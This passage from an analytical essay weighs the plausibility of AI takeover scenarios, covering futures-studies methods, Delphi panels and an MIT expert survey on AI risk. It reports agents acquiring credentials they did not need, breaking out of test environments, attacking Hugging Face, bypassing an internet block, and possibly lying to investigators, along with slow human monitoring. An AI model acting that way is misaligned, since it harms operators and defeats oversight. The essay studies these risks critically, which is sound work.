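Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts that agents will try to acquire resources, and the July records modestly support this. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed an interest in shared infrastructure or login details that they didn't need for their own task, looking for whatever might prove useful.

Holding on to resources is much harder than getting them. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI owned, powered and could switch off. To escape that control, an AI would need machines that nobody could find or would dare to turn off, and eventually a supply of chips and electricity that didn't depend on people. RAND's researchers made survival without human maintainers one of their four requirements, and it has no precedent. Clymer and *AI 2027* both rely on superhuman ability to fill this gap, so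 the evidence for this link depends on a forecast about the first one.

AI agents could get the resources more easily if people handed them over. Companies already give agents accounts, budgets and access to private data because it saves money, and taking these back might be expensive. That would make the link more plausible, but also make the story more like Kulveit's, with less need for a secret plot.

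### Would anyone stop it?

The human response in July was poor. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of an internal system caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, dealt with the weakness it had found, wiped the agents' message board and let experiments restart on 7 July. The agents had a new board by the following evening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were breaking out of test environments. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its side.

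A case in September went better, but the response was still slow. An agent got around a block on internet access to consult an outside chatbot. Berliner Zeitung reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that an employee began checking three minutes later. The agent was only stopped about two and a half hours after the unauthorized access.

These are precedents for delay, but each ended with the agents losing access. Critics can fairly object that the scenario requires people to fail every time, even after the danger is obvious. Companies and governments that ignored a warning in June might act very differently after a serious attack in July, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the October cases.

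Defenders can answer that U3 would be harder to catch than these agents, because it wouldn't leave its plans on a shared board. The investigation gives them some support. The investigators couldn't read all the records in the time they had, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have. If people need AI to supervise AI, a failure of the human response could begin with a report that nobody has time to check. That mechanism is reasonable, but it is far from evidence that the failure would be permanent.

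### Seven links and one July

The first five links (capable work, unwanted aims, concealment, rule-breaking and coordination) all occurred in the July incident, at least in small or partial forms. Separate laboratory results could not have shown that they would occur together. But the incident doesn't provide independent evidence for each link, because it involved one company, one kind of test and mostly one model.

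The remaining steps face the problem of Nordmann's "plausibility squared", because U3's final victory may be plausible only in a world that already contains a superintelligence with secret goals. Present evidence helps less with each step towards that world. Agents have lost their access after a few days and have cheated on a test, but this doesn't prove that people could shut down a far more capable system or that such a system would seek power.

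The opening of this kind of takeover scenario therefore meets the plausibility criteria, but the ending meets them only partly. "Wishful worry" is a poor description of the opening, because versions of it have happened. Bareis and colleagues are right that the conditions for the ending need much more support than most writers give them. The two weakest steps are those that turn a serious security incident into a permanent loss of power. The case is strong enough to justify looking hard for evidence on those two steps, but anyone who calls a takeover the likely outcome still has to provide that evidence.

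## Must a useful statement about the future sound ridiculous?

The weakest steps in a takeover story are the ones without precedent, which are also the most likely to make a listener laugh. Some futurists would tell the listener not to trust that reaction. Jim Dator, who taught futures studies at the University of Hawaii for decades, writes in *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not* (1995, later revised) that "any useful idea about the futures should appear to be ridiculous". He calls this, somewhat jokingly, one of his laws of the future. He expects people to respond to new ideas at first with words like "obscene", "stupid" and "science fiction". A defender of AI risk scenarios might be tempted to treat being called science fiction as a point in a scenario's favor.

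### Why the future looks absurd from here

Dator argues that new tools let people do things they couldn't do before, and that people who live differently come to value different things. But their ideas of what is normal come from life with the old tools, so an accurate description of later life will seem absurd or offensive to them until they get used to the changes. Someone in 1975 could easily have believed that telephones would get smaller, and still have laughed at the suggestion that people would use them to share photos of their lunch with strangers.

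Dator also distrusts the future that most people expect. In *Futures studies as applied knowledge*, Dator (1996) distinguishes trends that continue the recent past from cycles, which may be so long that nobody remembers the last one, and from "emerging issues", which hardly exist yet. Strategic plans mostly contain trends, but Dator thinks emerging issues matter most over thirty years or more, and nobody can find them by extrapolating. Sudden events such as the fall of the Berlin Wall also disrupt trends. Edge's *McCorduck's Law* calls linear projections of technology "often persuasive, almost always wrong".

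In 1830 the Swedish Navy planted more than 300,000 oaks on the island of Visingsö to provide timber for its ships, according to FARSIGHT, a Danish magazine about futures studies. The trees were ready in the 1970s, long after shipbuilders had switched to iron and steel. The plan probably didn't sound ridiculous in 1830, because the navy's ships were made of wood.

Dator goes further and says that what people consider the most likely future is often one of the least likely. That doesn't follow, because the expected future can be improbable and still be more probable than any single alternative. In a race with twenty horses, the favourite may have a 15% chance of winning. It will probably lose, but it's still more likely to win than any other horse.

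He contradicts his earlier claim in SOIF's *The prediction business*, an interview for a foresight organisation, where he says that no scenario is most or least likely and that continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation all deserve equal weight. Equal weighting also makes the chance of an outcome depend on how the scenarios are divided. If someone splits collapse into economic collapse and ecological collapse and weights all five scenarios equally, the chance of a collapse rises from a quarter to two fifths, though nothing in the world has changed.

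On Dator's view, listeners should put up with some strangeness, but he also admits that some futurists' ideas deserve ridicule. He gives futurists "the additional burden" of making a ridiculous idea plausible by collecting evidence for it and working out alternative ways it might develop.

Even with that condition, "any useful idea" is too strong. Suppose a school board counts this year's births in its district and estimates how many ten-year-olds it will have to teach in ten years. The estimate is useful, fairly reliable and dull. It isn't trivial to a board deciding whether to close a school, though Dator might call it that, since he thinks only the most trivial things in society can be predicted precisely.

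### One thousand claims

Even if every useful idea sounded ridiculous, most ridiculous ideas could still be useless, just as every winning lottery ticket is made of paper but most pieces of paper are not winning tickets.

Suppose somebody writes down 1,000 claims about the next fifty years and notes how each one sounds to people at the time, and 20 of them turn out to be true.

| | True | False | Total |
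|---|---|---|---|
| Sounded ridiculous | 18 | 588 | 606 |
| Sounded sensible | 2 | 392 | 394 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A person who hears a ridiculous claim today doesn't know whether it is true, so she needs the top row, where 18 out of 606 ridiculous claims are true, or about 3%. That is slightly better than the 2% for all claims and much better than the 0.5% for sensible ones. Dator's admirers look instead at the column of true claims, where 18 out of 20, or 90%, sounded ridiculous. Rejecting every ridiculous claim would therefore miss most of the truths on the list, though believing them all would mean being wrong 97% of the time.

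The small advantage for ridiculous claims depends on how often false claims sound ridiculous, which Dator doesn't specify. The table assumes 60%. If it were 90%, the same as for true claims, then 18 out of 900 ridiculous claims would be true, which is 2%, and sounding ridiculous would be no evidence either way. At 95%, about 1.9% of ridiculous claims would be true, so sounding ridiculous would count very slightly against a claim, even though 90% of true claims sound ridiculous.

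Dator wrote "useful" rather than "true", and his former student Sohail Inayatullah explains why that matters. In *Learnings From Futures Studies*, Inayatullah (2013) describes the futurist's job as disrupting the way people normally see things, if necessary with low-probability issues. At a meeting of European and Southeast Asian officials, he raised the idea that people might come to regard feeding meat to children as child abuse. One delegate was so angry that he poked Inayatullah several times and insisted that his own children were healthy. Inayatullah told him that the exercise was meant to make him think about what might disrupt his own organisation, and wasn't really about food.

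An idea can be useful in this way and still be false. But if "useful" means "disruptive", the maxim is nearly true by definition, because an idea that fits everyone's expectations doesn't disrupt them. In that case, the maxim isn't evidence about what will happen. The meeting may have made the delegate's thinking more flexible, but it gave him no new reason to expect a ban on sausages.

### The laughter people remember

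Popular lists of predictions that experts mocked and that later came true make mockery look like a good sign, because their compilers start with the successes. From the 1,000 claims in the example, such a list would include the 18 that were mocked and came true, and leave out the 588 that were mocked and did not. A story is also better if somebody laughed at the inventor, so compilers have a reason to look for the one sceptic and ignore the people who were merely uninterested.

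Science fiction benefits from the same habit. An article in the science fiction magazine Locus attributes the genre's apparent successes, including Jules Verne's submarine and William Gibson's cyberspace, solely to the law of averages. That may be unfair to writers who follow engineering closely, but nobody can tell how much credit they deserve by looking only at what they got right.

In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans quotes Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". Evans compares two machines that looked like expensive toys. The Wright brothers' aircraft could fly only about 200 metres, and the Bell Rocket Belt, which a pilot wore on his back, could fly for only 21 seconds. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years after the Wrights' flight, but the Rocket Belt never became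 more than a toy.

People at the time didn't need the laughter to tell these two machines apart. Nothing stopped engineers from improving the aircraft step by step, but the Rocket Belt used almost a litre of fuel per second, so a half-hour flight would have needed nearly two tonnes. Evans points out that engineers already knew this in 1962. He concludes that "people laughed at it" and "people always laugh" are both worthless as predictions, and that a forecaster needs a theory of why something will or won't get better. The 1,000 claims show that "worthless" is slightly too strong, since laughter could shift the odds a little in either direction, but the shift from 2% to 3% hardly matters to someone who knows how much fuel the machine burns.

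Having a theory doesn't guarantee the right answer. Evans also describes Hiram Maxim, who believed in the late nineteenth century that he had solved every problem of flight except the engine, because steam engines were too heavy for the power they produced. A sceptic who concluded that flight was impossible would have been correct about steam engines, but the internal combustion engine would have proved them wrong. Evans replies that hoping for an unknown invention isn't a plan. That is fair, though the possibility of such an invention can be a reason not to say "never".

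Dator's record includes a success and a failure, and either could mislead on its own. In the SOIF interview he recalls Hawaii 2000, a 1970 public exercise whose participants discussed something like the internet and described a handheld device much like a modern phone. They completely failed to foresee the revival of Hawaiian language and culture. In his 1996 text, Dator wrote that he didn't expect the campus-based system of higher education to survive even the 1990s. Many professors would have found that prediction ridiculous, and it was wrong, since campuses are still open.

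### What can anyone know about the future?

The maxim reflects an old dispute about what futurists study. Dator argues that nobody can study the future, because it doesn't exist, but that people can study "images of the future", the ideas people hold about it now. In *On the philosophical foundations of futures research*, Voros thinks the importance of these images is one of the few things most futurists would agree on. The images affect what happens. If parents in a mining town expect the mine to close, they may send their children to train for other work, which would make it harder to recruit workers for the mine.

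On this view, researchers could ask who expects an AI takeover and whether that changes where engineers choose to work. As with Grunwald's reading of visions, the researchers wouldn't learn from the answers whether a takeover could happen.

The sociologist Wendell Bell thought that futurists could do more than this. According to Voros, he argued that possibilities and dispositions exist in the present, so people can investigate them empirically even though they can't observe the future. For example, a glass on a shelf is fragile now, although nobody has dropped it, and people can test this by dropping another glass of the same make.

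Bell called his theory of knowledge critical realism. The futurist Peter Bishop, reviewing Bell's main book in the actuaries' newsletter Actuarial Futures (1998), places the theory between the view that science delivers certainty and the view that people can't know an objective world at all. A critical realist thinks that there are facts, that anyone can be mistaken about them, and that a person can have good reasons for a belief that turns out to be false. On this view, beliefs about the future are much like other beliefs, and futurists should try hard to refute one another's claims and provisionally keep the ones that survive.

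Bell also gave up the tactic that Dator's maxim seems to recommend. In *Creativity, Skepticism, and Visioning the Future*, Bell (2005) recalls that he used to introduce himself with astonishing forecasts, which left people wondering whether he was a creative thinker or "some kind of a kook". Later he opened by pointing out that everyone thinks about the future, for instance when choosing a college or buying a house. He liked to quote Richard Henshel's remark that futures conferences attract more frauds than any other kind of meeting but also produce more important ideas, and that the problem is how to get the ideas without the frauds. Bell's solution was to test the ideas, a burden much like Dator's.

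The usual objection is that nobody can refute a claim about what might happen. If a scenario describes a drought in 2040 and it rains all year, its writers can say they never predicted one. The University of Turku's *Scientific Realism and Futures Research. Cautious Remarks* (2023) connects this with the best-known argument for believing scientific theories, which is that their success would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. Futures research has no clear standard of success, so it can't use that argument. At most, it can become a "science of possibilities" supported by well-tested theories from other fields. Shala (2018), in *Foresight and Social Epistemology*, cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's point that somebody has to take responsibility for a prediction being correct, which the writers of a scenario don't do.

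Some of the sharpest criticism comes from inside the field. Fergnani and Chermack (2021), in *The resistance to scientific theory in futures and foresight*, call its norms and beliefs self-sabotaging because they prevent researchers from developing scientific theories of how foresight works in organisations. Bell's remedy, critical realism, hasn't been especially popular. Boonmavichit and Boossabong, in *Approaching Foresight through Critical Realism*, found it neglected among the approaches people use. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2022) recommends testing the field's tools experimentally. Experiments could show whether scenario planning helps managers make better decisions, but that wouldn't show that the scenarios are true.

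Bell's approach answers part of the objection, because a scenario usually relies on some claims about the present. If the drought scenario assumes that the city's reservoir leaks, an engineer can inspect the reservoir now. Researchers can likewise check a takeover scenario's claims about today's AI systems, but they can't yet check its claims about far more capable ones.

The maxim itself is much harder to refute. If people laugh at an idea that proves useful, that confirms the maxim, and Dator has already allowed for ridiculous ideas that prove worthless. Only a useful idea that nobody laughed at, like the school board's estimate, could count against him, and his supporters can always call such an idea trivial.

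### Strange ideas and plausibility tests

People who apply plausibility criteria look for precedents, so they tend to favour futures that resemble the past. Dator thinks the most important developments will have no precedent. If he is right, a reviewer who applies the criteria strictly could reject the most important scenarios.

*On examining Preposterous! futures* (2015), a post on Voros's blog The Voroscope, classes a future as merely possible if it depends on knowledge that people don't have yet, such as how to build a warp drive. It classes futures that people judge to be impossible as "preposterous". Voros encourages futurists to explore these because some of the most important changes in history once seemed preposterous. That argument is again based only on the cases that came true, but his practical advice is good. When people say that something will never happen, they are usually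 relying on an unstated assumption, so they should find it and check whether it is still true.

A village council in 1890 might have laughed at two predictions about medicine, one that most of the country's doctors would be women and another that hospitals would run on a machine that needs no source of energy. If the councillors followed Voros's advice, they would notice that they had rejected the first because they had never seen a woman practise medicine, in a country where few medical schools admitted women. They had rejected the second because it contradicts the conservation of energy, which physicists had tested for decades. The second reason is stronger, because the laws of physics stay the same, while custom is a poor guide to what people will do once the rules change.

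This removes much, but not all, of the conflict. Maxim's aeroplane broke no law of nature, but he couldn't identify an engine that would lift it. A careful reviewer would have had to mark that step as unsupported, but could have done so without calling powered flight impossible.

There is also a little evidence that openness to new ideas and caution can go together. Shala describes a study by the psychologist Hans Toch of predictions about the year 1952. The more accurate predictions were associated with an ability to foresee novelty and change, and with cautious wording. One old study can't establish much, but both results make sense, because a person has to think of a strange event before she can predict it, and a cautious statement is less likely to be wrong.

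A foresight team can apply the two standards at different stages. It can collect odd ideas without rejecting any, then ask for evidence before committing many resources to them. Inayatullah worked on something like this as an intern for Hawaii's courts, where he and others wrote research papers on emerging issues, including the rights of robots. The courts didn't have to believe that a robot would ever sue anyone to let an intern spend some time on the question. That was reasonable even for an idea that would probably come to nothing, though a larger commitment would have required a much better reason.

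### Using the maxim in the AI debate

If somebody dismisses an AI takeover as "straight out of a film", a defender can fairly cite Dator. How a claim sounds isn't evidence that it is false, and the critic should say which step he finds impossible. He may answer that a computer has no hands. People can check that assumption, and it's weak, because an AI agent with a bank account could pay someone to do the physical work.

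However, the defender hasn't gained any evidence for the story. She has shown that one reason for rejecting it was bad, but she still has to explain how an AI would keep its money and computers once people tried to take them back. People laughed at both the Wright brothers and the Rocket Belt, so neither she nor her critic can learn anything about AI by citing them.

If ridicule counted as evidence for a prediction, it would support predictions that contradict one another. Many people would laugh at the prediction that AI will abolish death within ten years, while engineers at an AI company might laugh harder at the prediction that AI will change very little. The evidence would also change with public opinion. The idea of AI that resists control probably provokes less laughter in government now that British planners and a US Senate subcommittee have taken it up, but that is no reason to think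 a takeover has become less likely.

Some defenders of AI risk scenarios cannot easily rely on Dator, because part of the argument for superhuman AI extends recent trends, which is the habit he most distrusts. He also advises people to run from anyone who tells them, "I know the future. Here it is! Do this!" This advice applies both to writers who are certain of extinction and to those who are certain of abundance.

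## What can a Delphi panel establish about AI risk?

When engineers can't supply the forecast an ethicist needs, Brey advises consulting a range of experts, for example in a Delphi panel. A panel might also help assess the ridiculous-sounding ideas Dator discusses, because experts may have better grounds for rejecting a claim than that it sounds odd. But nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so it isn't clear how much weight their combined opinion deserves.

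### Anonymity, rounds and feedback

Researchers at RAND brought the Delphi method into forecasting in the early 1960s, when they were mainly interested in the military potential of future technology. They wanted the knowledge of several experts without the drawbacks of a meeting. Rowe and Wright (1996) use the term "process loss" for when an informal discussion group does worse than its members' knowledge would allow, for instance because they communicate badly. Everyone may agree with a general who speaks first, or the one person who knows the answer may be too shy to interrupt.

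Sackman's *Delphi Critique* (1975) lists three features that the method's supporters consider essential: anonymity, repeated rounds with feedback, and a statistical summary. The summary is usually an average or median with some measure of spread, so the panellists don't have to negotiate a joint answer.

The organiser also controls the feedback. She may show the panel only the statistics, or she may ask people with unusual answers for their reasons and pass those on. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of a forecasting textbook, points out that panellists who never meet depend on the organiser for any important information. If she leaves out a useful comment, they can't learn of it from each other.

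### Seven engineers and a flooded tunnel

Suppose a city asks seven engineers how many days it will take to reopen a flooded road tunnel. In the first round they answer 20, 30, 35, 40, 60, 90 and 150. The median, or middle answer in order of size, is 40. One extreme answer hardly affects it. If the last engineer had said 1,500 days, the median would still be 40, while the mean would have risen from 61 to 254.

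The organiser sends everyone the seven answers and a note from the engineer who said 150. She has learned that the new pumps must come from abroad and will take four months to arrive. The table shows two ways the second round might go.

| | Answers in days | Median | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 20, 30, 35, 40, 60, 90, 150 | 40 | 130 |
| Second round, if the engineers follow the median | 35, 40, 40, 45, 50, 55, 70 | 45 | 35 |
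| Second round, if they believe the note | 100, 110, 120, 125, 130, 140, 150 | 125 | 50 |

The tunnel reopens after 130 days. Engineers who followed the median moved the group's median only five days closer to the truth, but they now appear to agree closely, so the city might confidently tell drivers to expect a reopening within ten weeks. Their first range included 130 days, but their second does not. Engineers who believed the note are off by only five days, even though they disagree more.

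An official who sees only the second-round statistics can't tell which of these happened without reading the reasons. The spread can also shrink without anybody changing an answer. If the engineer who said 150 drops out after the first round, the gap between the highest and lowest answers falls from 130 days to 70. And if all seven rely on the same faulty map of the tunnel, they may agree from the start, and more rounds won't reveal the fault.

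### Tests of the method, and a critic from RAND

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of combining opinions. Delphi groups did better than statistical groups, which combine separate answers without feedback, in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured methods.

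That is a respectable record, but it may not carry over to AI catastrophe, because experimenters can score a group only on questions whose answers are known or soon will be. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs from the original idea in important ways, which makes it difficult to generalize. A student who sees a median and adjusts her guess at the length of a river is doing something much simpler than an engineer who reads why a colleague disagrees with him. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, adds that there are few validation studies.

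Sackman, who worked at RAND himself, was much harsher. He examined about 150 Delphi studies and thought the method failed to meet professional standards for psychological tests and questionnaires. He complained of vague questions, snap judgements on complex issues and unsystematic choices of experts. He also found considerable evidence that experts and laypeople gave indistinguishable results in most cases.

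Sackman thought that much of the agreement among Delphi panelists came from group suggestion. He compared this to the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who watch the light together tend to converge on an estimate of how far it has moved, although it hasn't moved. Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it. He was more careful about the studies he had not examined, and wrote that it was "suggested, but not proven" that most Delphi results were unreliable.

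Defenders of Delphi can fairly reply to part of this criticism that vague questions and hasty answers would spoil any survey, so they are reasons to run panels better. Sackman also says he didn't systematically compare Delphi with rival forecasting techniques. An official who needs advice quickly may have to choose between a panel and a meeting, and Rowe and Wright's later count favours the panel.

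The finding about laypeople is harder to answer, because if experts give the same forecasts as everyone else, a better questionnaire won't make their expertise more useful for forecasting. Success in short experiments also doesn't answer Sackman's complaint that nobody had checked most Delphi answers against independent facts.

### 24 risks and two scenarios

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Delphi panel of 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team, based at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, held three rounds between September and November 2025. The questions covered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content and environmental harm to AI systems that pursue their own goals. These categories came from a catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists.

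Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed no additional measures against AI risks, while "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that governments and organisations would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. In the later rounds, panellists saw the others' answers and comments and could revise their own.

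Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for only five risks, though it was at least 5% for all 24. The table gives four examples.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
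| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The category closest to an AI takeover is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The panel's estimate of the probability that this would cause a catastrophe fell by 8 percentage points to 9% with mitigations, so it must have been about 17% without them.

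Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the panel's own answers and averaging each one. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, indicates how much the average might vary with another group of similar experts. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the real risk lies in that range. The interval also doesn't account for mistakes the panellists share, so a very large panel could produce a very narrow interval around a wrong answer.

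The ranking of risks is also less firm than it looks. Saeri and colleagues name five risks as the most severe, based on average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, but those five averages range only from 3.44 to 3.49. When all the panellists chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

### When a catastrophe costs 100 billion dollars

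In this study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, a threat to humanity's existence, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a total surveillance state or a worldwide collapse of democracy. According to the survey instructions published by MIT FutureTech, panellists had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a large enough financial loss counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

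The panel's financial threshold is only a tenth of the one in Carlsmith's report, and lower than the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

Losses could also accumulate to the threshold without any one disaster. One panellist thought it would be hard, even with mitigations, to keep losses from AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Another asked whether to count all the harm from AI or only the harm that would not have happened without it. This matters for a medical tool that misses some sick patients but replaces a blood test that many of them would never have had.

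The panel's figures are therefore not estimates of the chance of extinction. The 10% threshold that 18 risks reached differs from the 10% chance that AI "kills us all" in the survey Scher cited. Forecasters in earlier tournaments, which counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed 800 million people, gave estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030.

Even the category about AI pursuing its own goals covers much more than a takeover. One panellist included in it a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while trying to complete its task. Enough accidents of this kind could do $100 billion of damage without giving any AI system lasting power. The "dangerous capabilities" category is broader still, since it includes the misuse of AI by people.

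The categories also overlap. If someone used AI to design a biological weapon, the attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but if all eighteen were the same event, the chance would be 10%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, therefore warns against combining the figures.

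### Who answered, and who didn't

Saeri and colleagues found experts through their own database, recommendations from participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. They could track responses only for the database and the recommendations. They invited 826 people through these two channels, and 163 completed the survey.

The other 663 may have been busy, but people who think AI risk is exaggerated are probably less willing to answer a long questionnaire about 24 kinds of it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk and governance. These requirements are reasonable, but they tend to exclude scientists who consider the subject a waste of time. Those who qualify may know the arguments about AI risk better than most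 people, but many may have entered the field because they already found those arguments convincing, just as many theologians were already convinced by the arguments for God's existence.

The number of people who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 125 for AI pursuing its own goals. Asking people only about what they know is sensible, but it will raise the figures for every risk if researchers choose to study whatever worries them most.

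Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. If the 58 who dropped out differed in their answers from those who stayed, their absence could have affected the results in the same way as the tunnel engineer's.

The paper has 188 authors, many of whom were panellists. Co-authorship is fair credit for answering three rounds of questions, but many panellists have therefore also signed the paper's call for "urgent, concrete action". An expert who thought the risks were minor would have had less reason to sign. The author list also includes staff of MIRI and the Centre for Future Generations, so the panel isn't a fully independent check on the scenarios those organisations publish. Saeri and colleagues reduce these problems by keeping authors with competing interests out of the analysis and by publishing the data, which critics can reanalyse.

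The panel gave its last answers in November 2025, about eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack might have raised the figures for AI pursuing its own goals, or some panellists might have taken comfort from how quickly Hugging Face stopped it.

### An average is not an agreement

Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They counted the panel as agreeing if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it, although their supplement puts the second threshold at 50%. By the study's standard, the panel agreed on many of the extreme ratings. It considered AI users and the public highly vulnerable to most risks, and held developers of general-purpose AI and governments mainly responsible.

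The probabilities of catastrophe didn't have to pass any such test. They are averages of widely varying answers. If half of a panel said 3% and the other half 40%, the average would be 21.5%, the same as the figure for dangerous capabilities, although nobody had given that answer. Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe, particularly for risks without a historical record, such as AI pursuing its own goals.

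The written comments help explain why. One panellist expected AI systems by 2030 to complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought that misaligned systems could then carry out long attacks on infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems to cause smaller harms, and so put less weight on the extremes. Others denied that AI has goals of its own. One panellist replied that an agent has a goal in the relevant sense if it acts outside human intentions.

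Testing can show how long an AI system can work alone. Whether a coding agent's subtask counts as a "goal" depends partly on how the word is defined, so two experts who expect the same events could give very different probabilities. A later round could remove that disagreement by defining "goal" more narrowly.

The panellist who defended the wider definition was answering a sentence in an AI-generated summary of the comments, which the organisers had placed above the comments. Such summaries make a panel of this size easier to follow, but they also give a language model some influence over which arguments the experts notice.

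More evidence won't settle every disagreement, because panellists could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whom to blame. Some compared AI developers to social media platforms, which they thought should bear most of the responsibility for what spreads on them. Another compared developers to knife makers, who would have to sell blunt knives if they were responsible for every stabbing.

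### Belief without a track record

Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts anyone can check whether it rains on about a fifth of such days. The panellists have not been able to practise forecasting AI catastrophes in this way. They are also specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

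Coverage of the study sometimes omits the caveat. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade news report, describes the same figures as "calibrated expert beliefs". It also uses the study to criticize a debate "fixating on science-fiction scenarios". But the risk with the highest probability of catastrophe includes AI systems that deceive people and spread copies of themselves, so the study gives little support for dismissing such scenarios.

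The researchers also go further at times than their own caveat allows. The study's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The paper cites American dam safety guidelines to support this. In the press release, Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, makes a similar comparison with nuclear power and aviation and calls the findings "a call to arms".

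Like the flood insurer, dam engineers have records to work from. The panel had none for most of its risks, so the comparison makes the panel's 10% look more reliable than it is. Still, a government doesn't need a calibrated figure before it takes precautions. If most of the engineers who had examined a dam were worried, a sensible mayor would pay for an inspection even if their percentages were guesses.

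The difference between the two scenarios needs similar caution. The estimate for AI pursuing its own goals fell from about 17% to 9%, but this isn't evidence that modest measures would roughly halve the risk. The researchers described the measures in a single sentence, so each panellist may have imagined different ones. Saeri and colleagues add that the highest figures had the most room to fall.

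### Questions a panel could answer better

A Delphi panel can show what informed people believe and, if they explain themselves, why they differ. Only nine members of this panel said they worked for a frontier AI company, so it is good evidence that serious concern about AI extends well beyond the companies that sell it. But a panel can't show that its members' beliefs are true, and a third round doesn't give them any information about 2030 that they lacked in the first.

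An organiser examining the takeover scenario could learn more from a panel by asking about particular steps. One of the two weakest steps is an AI system's lasting control of computers and money. To test that step, she could ask people who run data centres, banks and power grids how long they would need to remove an AI system that had copied itself onto their machines.

Suppose most panellists say less than a day, but one says three weeks, because nobody would dare to switch off machines that also hold a hospital's records. Her answer would barely affect the median, but it would be the most useful one, because the organiser could then ask the hospital whether it has a backup.

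## How accurate have foresight methods and AI scenarios been?

Nobody can yet check most of what experts believe about AI catastrophe, but forecasters have made smaller predictions whose dates have passed, such as how well AI would do in a mathematics competition and how much AI companies would earn. Futurists have made similar claims about other technologies for decades.

### Scoring a forecast

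A weather forecaster is well calibrated if her percentages match how often it rains, but that alone doesn't make her useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, she could say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score also rewards her for telling wet days from dry ones. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The scorer subtracts the outcome from the forecaster's probability and squares the result. If she says 70% and it rains, her score is:

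(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain gets a Brier score of 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning averages 0.21 over many days. Another who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one averages 0.01, although she is slightly worse calibrated than the first because she should have been more confident.

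The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, introduced a more intuitive version of the accuracy score in March 2026. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, always forecasting even odds scores 50%, perfect foresight scores 100%, and the change leaves every ranking the same.

A scenario without probabilities cannot be scored this way, because there is no number to compare with the outcome, but it can still contain specific claims. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote that scenario, defends its detail by saying that it gives people particular hypotheses to examine.

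A grader can list a scenario's dated claims and mark each one right, partly right or wrong. This produces a hit rate, which is cruder than a Brier score because a writer can raise it by including things everybody already expects. Some claims are also too vague to mark. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives the example "robotics will become more important", which almost any later development could confirm. A claim that driverless vehicles will do a particular military supply job by a particular year leaves much less room for argument.

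### Half a century of technology forecasts

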